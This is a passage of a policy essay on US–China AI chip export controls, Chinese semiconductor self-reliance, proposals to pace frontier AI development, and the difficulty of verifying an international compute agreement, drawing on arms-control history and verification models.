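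China's plan to build its own chip industry dates from 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. The government followed it with the "Made in China 2025" programme in 2015 and a national AI strategy in 2017. Feith adds that Chinese companies came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to push them. He concludes that relaxing the controls would subsidise China's effort to replace foreign chips.

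But a government plan doesn't show what companies would have done if free to choose. If Huang's figures are right, Nvidia still had about 95 percent of its Chinese market in early 2021, more than six years after the plan. Chinese buyers evidently preferred the better chip as long as they could rely on getting it.

The memory maker YMTC had removed American parts from its supply chain by 2021, a year before the main restrictions. Supporters of controls can cite this as good evidence that the 2022 controls did not start the split. However, it is poor evidence that American pressure played no part. Washington had been tightening its controls since 2018 and had cut off Huawei by 2020, so YMTC could see what might happen to it.

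Chinese spending on chipmaking tools rose sharply after 2022. China's share of ASML's DUV machine sales grew from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. China spent $38 billion on products and services from the big foreign toolmakers in 2024. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among those toolmakers' top customers from 2022 to 2024. Chinese fabs were probably buying machines while they still could. China's share may also have risen because other customers bought less, since memory makers outside China cut their investment in 2023.

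Doves can cite this buying spree as evidence that controls made China build faster, while hawks can cite it as evidence that controls with large gaps are worse than either strict controls or none, because they warn China of restrictions but still let it buy.

The offer of H20 and H200 chips is the closest thing to a test of the doves' theory. After Washington allowed H20 sales in July 2025, Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Most of the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong in November 2026 still needed Chinese import approval. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted to be independent.

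Feith suggests that China may also be reluctant to buy the H200 because some officials in Beijing are holding out for Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips, or because Chinese companies already get better chips by smuggling and renting. Beijing's refusal was only partial. The House committee reported that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, with more than 400,000 chips expected, although far fewer reached the mainland. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said the purpose of importing was "to catch up better".

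The export controls have probably sped up the split by convincing Chinese companies that foreign supply is unreliable. Removing the controls now would not necessarily slow it much, because companies that might want to return to Nvidia need permission from the Chinese government, which has spent several years preparing to do without Nvidia.

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking tools also affect the split differently. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on tools limits how many chips SMIC can make for Huawei. SMIC is already running at nearly full capacity, so it cannot make many more chips this year, even with the extra demand. Over several years, the extra customers can help pay for new fabs, if China can equip them. From 2022 to 2024, the United States restricted the strongest AI chips while its toolmakers and their foreign rivals sold record amounts of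 equipment to China. This was about the worst combination for verification based on counting chips at TSMC, because it raised demand for Chinese-made chips while helping China build the capacity to make them.

The SCALE Act, a bill that the House committee supports, would link chip sales to what China can make. It would block American chips for which China has no equivalent in large-scale production, and raise the limit as Chinese production improves. American companies could then compete with Huawei's current products without giving Chinese developers much more computing power than they could get at home. The disadvantage is that Nvidia could compete only after Huawei had built a comparable product.

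The numbers below are Rhodium Group's estimates of how many times more computing power the United States might have than Chinese firms by 2030 under two policies. In the first, the US government allows more access but channels Chinese rentals through large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces strict controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
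|---|---|---|
| More access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Judged by relative computing power, the doves' warning about self-reliance is not enough to defeat the case for strict controls. The United States would have five times as much computing power as China whether strict controls made Chinese chip production grow quickly or continued access to American chips kept it slow.

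An inspector would see the result differently. If the United States has 100 units of computing power in every case, Chinese firms with more access have 20 units when domestic production grows slowly and 33 when it grows quickly. With strict controls, they have about 6 and 20. Rapid growth therefore adds 13 or 14 units of Chinese-made computing power under either policy, which is about 40 percent of the resulting Chinese total with more access and about 70 percent with strict controls.

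Strict controls would thus leave China with less computing power overall, but foreign companies would have records for a smaller share of it. Whether this is better depends on the agreement. For MIRI's proposed halt, the absolute number of hidden chips matters most, and controls increase that number only if they make Chinese production grow faster. Plan A could still work with more hidden chips.

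### What Washington can see

American officials learn from a licensed sale which company bought a chip, but they may soon lose track of the chip. The House committee quotes a letter from members of Congress about inspections of exported chipmaking tools in China. According to the letter, American officials need permission from the Chinese government, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel escort them. If inspections of AI chips worked the same way, an owner would have plenty of time to move the chips before officials arrived.

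Smuggled chips are even harder to find. Feith cites a median estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. Unlike chips made entirely in China, they appear in TSMC's records, so an inspector with access to those records would at least know they exist.

Strict controls could make smuggling more profitable, and legal sales could make it less so. However, Chinese buyers still pay smugglers for Blackwell chips, and none of the current administration's sales proposals would let them buy those chips legally. Rhodium concludes that under either policy, the US government would have to close the smuggling routes and regulate chip rentals.

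Chips that Chinese labs rent abroad are easier to monitor than chips in China. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s that it rented in Thailand. It would be much harder to say publicly which chips a lab used in a closed Chinese data centre. Rhodium's first policy would make monitoring easier still by moving Chinese customers to American cloud companies, which American officials can question more easily than small operators in South-east Asia. But Chinese developers would know this and might keep their most sensitive work in China.

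Records help only if officials act on them. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium recounts press reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed restricting the company for months. Commerce added Megaspeed to its restricted list on 23 November 2026, after the story became a scandal. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) urge legislators to use the affair to close the remaining loopholes.

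The Megaspeed case shows the risk of any registry that relies on sellers. Nvidia knows more than almost anyone about where its chips go, but it also profits from selling them. An international inspectorate would need direct access to the company's records, preferably under a law that punishes false reports.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. The signatories' central request does not mention China, and IFP observes that it could cover many different policies. But *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a fear among American labs and policymakers that if they slow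 down alone, Chinese developers will take the lead. An international effort would relieve that fear only if China took part.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a more specific proposal with three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. The evaluators could help establish whether an American company is keeping its promises, but not whether a Chinese one is.

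The same essay called on Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) kept both parts of that position, arguing that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei rejected a pause in AI development, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

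Rhodium explains how these positions fit together. If AI that builds its successors is dangerous enough to require limits on the pace of development, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down as well. Export controls are a way to slow China without its consent. On this view, they substitute for an agreement until governments can verify one.

Export controls could provide useful time for building monitoring equipment, but probably not enough unless that work is already well under way. Harack and colleagues think states need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on data-centre computing under difficult conditions. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months now and a little over two years in the best case.

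In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about the order of steps. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume development and look for ways to slow China down only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

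A pause by the United States alone might persuade Beijing because it would involve a sacrifice, which is also why it has little support in Washington. It is easier to win political support for Amodei's order of events, but Chinese officials would then have to negotiate about safety with a government that is openly trying to keep China behind.

### What each policy offers in a negotiation

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's September essay as evidence that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The essay was one executive's opinion, but the US government is largely pursuing the combination of policies it described.

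Triolo's claim that controls rule out cooperation is too strong. In September 2026, with the chip controls still in force, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and IFP saw a chance to raise verification in the governments' planned talks on AI risk. The trade truce also survived the first weeks of the November rule. The hotline is a modest step, since it does not require either side to admit inspectors, but it shows that officials can discuss AI safety while they argue about chips.

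Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, and to give it up in exchange for pacing. For export controls to work as such a threat, China has to believe the pressure would end once it agreed. Some bills before Congress could make that harder to promise. The AI OVERWATCH Act, for example, would write limits on chip exports into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive sales. A president can suspend a BIS rule during trade talks, as Trump did with the Affiliates Rule, but could not simply suspend a statute.

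Continued sales give Washington a different kind of leverage, because it can threaten to stop them. But chips China has already bought would keep working for years, so the threat would mainly affect its future growth. Each threat would also give Chinese officials another reason to avoid depending on American chips. China can make threats too, and according to Feith, the administration shelved the Affiliates Rule after Beijing threatened retaliation.

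The United States could offer to sell chips in return for access to Chinese fabs, a more demanding version of Triolo's proposal to ease some controls. H200s would have been a valuable offer a few years ago, but Beijing has been slow to import those already approved, which suggests that it would now concede less for them. China would probably concede more for advanced lithography machines. These would also help it most to make chips that don't appear in TSMC's records, so American negotiators would need lasting access to the fabs before they could safely offer the machines.

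## China's case for self-reliance and its stated terms for AI agreements

China's leaders would weigh any American offer of chips or machines against their long-standing aim of not needing either. In April 2016, Xi Jinping told officials and technology executives that reliance on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger in the internet field. At the time, American companies could still sell China nearly any commercial chip.

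Two years later the US Commerce Department showed how damaging such reliance could be. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and in April 2018 the department barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and recovered only because President Trump accepted a large fine and new management in place of the ban. American officials saw ZTE as a company that had broken the law twice, but Chinese officials also saw that a single order from Washington could shut down a company with about 75,000 employees.

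### What the plans require

In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs along the whole production chain in chips, basic software, precision instruments and several other fields.

The detailed requirements are less public. Besides telling state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips, officials have reportedly told state-owned companies to replace foreign business software by 2027. Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers, although the government had published no such rule and allowed exceptions where Chinese tools were not good enough.

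Foreign toolmakers' sales records would show less about a fab that follows the equipment rule, though they would still include any lithography machines it bought from ASML.

Chinese officials also use the language of AI safety to describe self-reliance. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies discusses the word "controllable", which appears constantly in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An AI system that runs on Nvidia chips could therefore fail to count as "controllable" even if it does exactly what its owners want.

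### The response to the November rule

The day after BIS released its rule on rented computing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for American law applied abroad. China itself claimed a similar power in 2025 over foreign goods made with its rare earths. Guo and the commerce ministry said the rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed.

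Xi was milder when he met Trump two days later. In the official Chinese account, he asks the two sides to address each other's economic concerns and does not mention chips (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

Chinese state media have described the controls partly as an opportunity. In the nationalist newspaper Global Times, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes an industry analyst, Ma Jihua, who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to Chinese chips. But the same article also quotes Xiang Ligang, the commentator who had criticised Amodei's essay, as saying that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". He cited the cost of large training clusters and said the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

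Xiang thinks China can match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap and widely available. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate that Tao cites. Serving them requires a great many chips but not record-breaking training runs, so a limit on China's total chips would probably hurt this strategy more than a limit on the size of training runs.

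### What China asks of other countries

The Chinese government released its main proposal for international AI rules in July 2025. In the text, reproduced in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government describes AI as an international public good. It asks governments to build more computing infrastructure, help poorer countries use it, share information about threats and develop common ways of testing AI for risks. It proposes no limits on computing power and no inspections.

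A year later, Xi (2026) went further on risk in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, calling for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati says this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She is not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean, an AI system pursuing its own aims. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. She connects the change with the progress of Chinese models, which are now good enough to pose some of the same risks as American ones.

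Xi also made two demands in the speech that bear on any agreement about chips. He opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above another's. Chinese officials describe the export controls in these terms. He also asked countries to prevent "new historical injustice in AI" by helping the Global South. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes, regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not mention access to chips or verification.

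China has created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, to pursue this agenda. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The foreign ministry says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South, and the ministry's summary of the agreement lists no inspection powers.

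Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. WAICO's members could give it inspectors later, but Washington would probably have little trust in inspectors based in Shanghai, just as Beijing has little trust in TSMC's records.

### Official talks on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and saw the talks as a way to manage specific risks. The Chinese government saw them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, rather like earlier talks on climate change. Its delegation also protested about American restrictions on Chinese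 AI, so China has linked safety to chips since these first talks.

In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of verification, which would require inspecting nuclear command systems, and neither government would allow that. The understanding may hold anyway, because neither government has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. Both would be much more tempted to break a limit on AI training.

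The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for about two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds this remarkable, given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

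The first new round of AI talks took place in September as part of the trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This could make it easier to bargain over chips and safety together, since Bessent has had a leading role in both. But a tariff dispute could also delay the safety talks.

At their Washington summit later that month, the leaders approved a regular AI dialogue alongside the incident hotline, with the next exchange due in November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the hotline or what each would have to tell the other.

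Bessent reported another agreement after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. This is a much weaker promise because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once the operation had started. The Chinese account of the meeting includes only Xi's general wish to keep AI under human control. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

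Neither government has an agency ready to carry out a more detailed agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine Chinese ministries, agencies and networks with an interest in AI safety, none of them clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models. An American inspector who found a discrepancy in a Chinese data centre might not know which of them to contact. In the United States, several bodies are competing over a voluntary evaluation process that concentrates on cyber risks.

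### Inspections China already accepts

China has worked with foreign inspectors on nuclear power for decades. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and agreed in 1988 to let the agency inspect civilian sites. The inspected sites have included a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province that uses Russian centrifuges. The China Atomic Energy Authority is the inspectors' point of contact.

These inspections are much less demanding than a chip count. China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it chooses which sites to offer, and the IAEA selects from that list. The inspectors confirm that material at a chosen site stays in peaceful use, but they do not have to account for all of China's nuclear material. China also stopped sending the agency yearly figures for its civilian plutonium after 2017.

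The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more useful precedent because it applies the same rules to every member. China has hosted hundreds of inspections under the convention since 1997, many at ordinary chemical plants. Chinese leaders evidently can accept foreign inspectors in commercial factories if American factories have to admit them too.

Accurate figures would also be useful to Beijing. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and elsewhere under-reported pollution and tampered with monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A province that wanted to protect its leading AI company might likewise falsify a chip census.

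Some prominent Chinese scientists openly support work on verification. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western colleagues in calling for research that would let states check safety claims by developers and possibly by other states. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Her centre has held talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019.

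Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but these do not provide for foreign inspectors. Beijing would be especially reluctant to accept American chips with built-in tracking, as it has already questioned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip.

### The fear of a frozen gap

The Chinese government has long distrusted arms control that starts while it is behind. In 1963 it denounced the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a fraud meant to preserve the existing powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the following year. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, by which time it had a well-established arsenal. When the first Trump administration asked China to join nuclear talks with Russia in 2020, the Chinese official Fu Cong said China would happily take part the next day if the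 United States reduced its nuclear arsenal to China's level.

No government has formally proposed a chip registry to Beijing, so China's response is unknown. Counting chips would not by itself stop anyone from making more, but Chinese officials could reasonably expect a count to be the first step towards a cap that would preserve whatever ratio of American to Chinese chips the inspectors found.

A declaration would also give Washington information it could use against China. Production records would show how many working chips SMIC gets from each wafer, and so how well the American controls on tools are working. Chinese owners would have to report smuggled chips too, so an honest declaration would give American prosecutors leads. The US government could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date and promise to keep the registry from BIS, but that would pardon the smuggling it is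 trying to stop.

Whether a freeze would hurt China depends on what would happen without one. IFP estimates that the United States now has about ten times as much usable computing power as China. In three of Rhodium's four scenarios for 2030, that lead shrinks to between three and five times, so Chinese firms would do better without a freeze. In the fourth, which assumes strict American controls and slow growth in Chinese production, the lead grows to 17 times, and they would do better with one. The comparison is rough because the two organisations may not measure computing power in the same way. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. If he is right, a freeze might suit Beijing better than either government seems to think.

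CSIS's estimates of AI chip numbers at the end of 2025 can be used to compare some possible terms for an agreement. They count each chip equally, although American chips are faster on average.

| Terms | Chips in the United States | Chips in China | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both stocks | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | China stays at about a third of the American number |
| Both sides cut by half | 7.2 million | 2.3 million | The ratio stays the same |
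| Equal ceiling at China's level | 4.6 million | 4.6 million | The United States gives up 9.7 million chips |
| Equal ceiling at the American level | Up to 14.3 million | Up to 14.3 million | China has to obtain 9.7 million more |
| Equal limit on each training run | No limit | No limit | The United States can still run more models and experiments |

An equal limit on training runs is probably the easiest of these for China to accept. It would treat both countries alike, as Fu demanded for nuclear weapons, and let China build the large stock of chips it needs to serve its own users. The United States would give up its advantage in the kind of computing where Xiang says China struggles. American leaders would accept this only if they feared the next generation of models more than they valued being first to build them. Inspectors would still need to look for hidden clusters, so the agreement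 would still require a count.

Timing makes any of these bargains harder. A count would be most accurate if it were done early, but Chinese leaders have a reason to wait until their own industry is stronger. They would then give up less under equal terms, and they could leave an agreement without losing access to foreign chips.

The United States could try to bring the date forward by offering access in exchange for inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets states share in civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. For AI, rented computing may be a better offer than H200s. Tencent's complaint about the November rule shows that Chinese companies want it, and Beijing has not restricted it as it has imported chips. BIS could license larger rentals at data centres in Malaysia or Singapore on condition that both governments can monitor them.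 The chips would stay outside China and in TSMC's records. But Washington could withdraw the licences at any time, and Chinese leaders have spent a decade trying to escape that kind of dependence.

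## The case that an AI agreement could not be adequately verified

All these bargains assume that each government could tell whether the other was complying. Some arms control specialists doubt this, and most of their objections would apply even with a complete chip registry and perfect power meters.

### A capability without an inventory

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. Arms control works by counting objects and capping their number. AI is a general-purpose capability, they argue, so the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector who came at both times would find the same equipment. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their paper, after a conversation with one of them.)

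A treaty on how people use AI models would have this problem. The proposals described so far avoid it by counting chips or measuring training runs. Dodge and Hochberg argue that nobody can inspect or cap computing time either, but their own recommendation suggests otherwise. They want the United States to deny China computing power through strict controls on chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing, including chips already sold. To enforce these controls, American officials would need to know where the chips are and who is using them, which is most of what a registry would record. Dodge and Hochberg also describe how poorly officials police the present controls, but this counts against an export ban as much as against a treaty. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting where servers with Nvidia chips were going.

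They cite estimates that give the American chokepoints a half-life of five to ten years. By the mid-2030s, the United States could have lost much of its advantage without having gained an agreement.

### Cheating by one side

Dodge and Hochberg expect that Beijing would sign an AI treaty and break it, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record in the Cold War as precedents. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), adds that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a fair example. Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s, but the United States did not accuse it publicly until 2014 and stayed in the treaty until 2019.

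But an intention to cheat does not make verification impossible. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if monitoring would expose cheating immediately, a state can make a deal even with a rival it distrusts, because the rival would gain nothing by cheating. American courts would also be unlikely to expose a project that the US government had classified, so they are a weaker safeguard than Dodge and Hochberg imply.

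A second supply chain strengthens this objection, because a Chinese agency could then build a large secret cluster using only chips that don't appear in foreign companies' records.

### What inspectors would learn besides compliance

Arms races cost both sides money that they could save by agreeing to stop, yet states rarely agree. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance can usually also see things that the inspectors' government could use in a war or an arms race. In their view, fear of cheating can't fully explain the refusals, because a state could always prove its innocence by letting inspectors go anywhere.

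Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. If we ignore the discount on future gains, the monitored state will keep the deal when:

**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k**

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from successful cheating, and *k* is the cost of trying. The right side is the cheat's expected gain. The left side is the expected loss, because either success or detection ends the deal.

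Suppose a secret effort to violate an AI agreement has a 20 percent chance of success, the reward for complying is worth 10, and the attempt uses resources worth 1. To deter the attempt, the chance of detection has to be at least 37.5 percent if success is worth 30, and at least 75 percent if success is worth 45. A government that expects the first superhuman AI to bring a lasting advantage would value success very highly, so an AI agreement might need extremely good monitoring.

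There is also a limit to how much monitoring a state will allow. With too much access, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learnt than by keeping the deal. If the most access the monitored state can safely allow gives a 60 percent chance of detection, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed his weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding something.

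A large data centre may hold a similar mixture of secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to the monitoring of training runs. Inspectors might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even confirmations that each run followed the rules, with no other detail, could reveal how fast the laboratory runs experiments, especially to someone who also had satellite images and records of power use. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems might infer from the stored data. Better analysis can therefore make a state less willing to accept monitoring, a possibility that *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) raises for arms control in general.

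The usual reply is to design checks that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. For the 1987 treaty, American negotiators instead proposed access to a single missile plant. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. The hashes and trusted clusters described earlier serve the same purpose. Daley would also let the inspected side check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and says it is still conjecture whether it would work against a determined state.

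The split in the chip supply chain greatly strengthens Coe and Vaynman's objection. They distinguish between deals that a state can monitor by itself and deals that need the other side's cooperation. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because nobody could build a battleship in secret. TSMC's records similarly help Washington monitor the chips TSMC makes without China's cooperation, but counting SMIC's chips would require that cooperation. Beijing has never had a similar way to monitor American chips by itself.

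### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

Some technologies are much easier to control than others. *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study of 24 military technologies, examines how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

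| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles | Warships, combat aircraft |
| **Military uses hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites |

States have reached agreements in every part of this table except the bottom right, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Almost every attempt there failed. In 1984, for example, the Reagan administration rejected a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons partly because ordinary spacecraft could serve as weapons. Inspections might have distinguished the weapons from other spacecraft, but the administration thought they could reveal too much about American satellites.

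Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They are probably right about a treaty that banned only military AI. But a rule on the size of training runs can apply to every run whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to distinguish a weapons project from a chatbot. Coe and Vaynman similarly note that, between the world wars, the great powers could have made a limit on mechanised armies much easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That ban would have hurt the civilian economy, as would a low limit on all AI training.

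Such a rule deals with only half of the problem, because the data centres inspectors visited would still mix commercial, military and intelligence work. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. Under such limits, other governments could respond only after the damage was done, which might be acceptable for a cyberattack but not for an AI system that its developers could no longer control.

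All of this would be true if TSMC made every AI chip in the world.

### Advance notice of large training runs

States could also ask less of each other. Daley describes an agreement under which the United States and China could train whatever they liked but would have to announce every training run above a certain size before it began. An undeclared run above that size would be a violation. Laboratories and data-centre operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and could ask to visit if something did not match.

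This would avoid freezing the gap between the two countries, which Beijing fears, and give both governments time to prepare for a much stronger model. It would also lower the reward for cheating, because a government that hid a training run would gain only surprise. But a country that expects to win a decisive lead would have little reason to warn its rival. Daley thinks the arrangement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead would last.

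Inspectors would have to detect violations quickly. A training run that takes 90 days on 5,000 H100s would take about nine days on 50,000, if the larger cluster worked as efficiently. Inspectors who reviewed the records once a month might discover the run only after the developer had finished the model and copied it elsewhere. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access.

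He also accepts that training runs will be a useful measure only for a time. Reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run to declare.

### How many inspections are enough

Even good evidence leaves some doubt, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) argues that this decision is political. States agree on verification when the important players want a deal and think workable checks will not burden them too much. Players who don't want a deal use the technical difficulties to block it.

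The attempt to ban all nuclear tests shows how this happens. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), American officials then received new data that wrongly suggested the scientists had been too optimistic about telling tests from earthquakes. Critics also worked out ways to evade a ban, such as setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity to muffle the shock. Daley notes that the muffling effect was real but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

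On-site inspections were supposed to settle the doubtful cases. The United States at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, later eight to ten, and by early 1963 seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, usually offered three and said any more would amount to spying. In December 1962 he said he was accepting an American offer of two to four inspections, but Washington denied having made one. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces the confusion to two conversations, held without an interpreter, in which the American negotiator Arthur Dean believed he had suggested eight to ten.

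The American figure of 20 inspections a year was a fifth of the unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union, so there were about 100 tremors a year. Suppose ten were secret tests, inspectors chose sites at random and a visit always exposed a test. Three inspections would have a 27 percent chance of catching at least one test, seven a 53 percent chance and 20 a 90 percent chance. With only one secret test, the chances would be 3, 7 and 20 percent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

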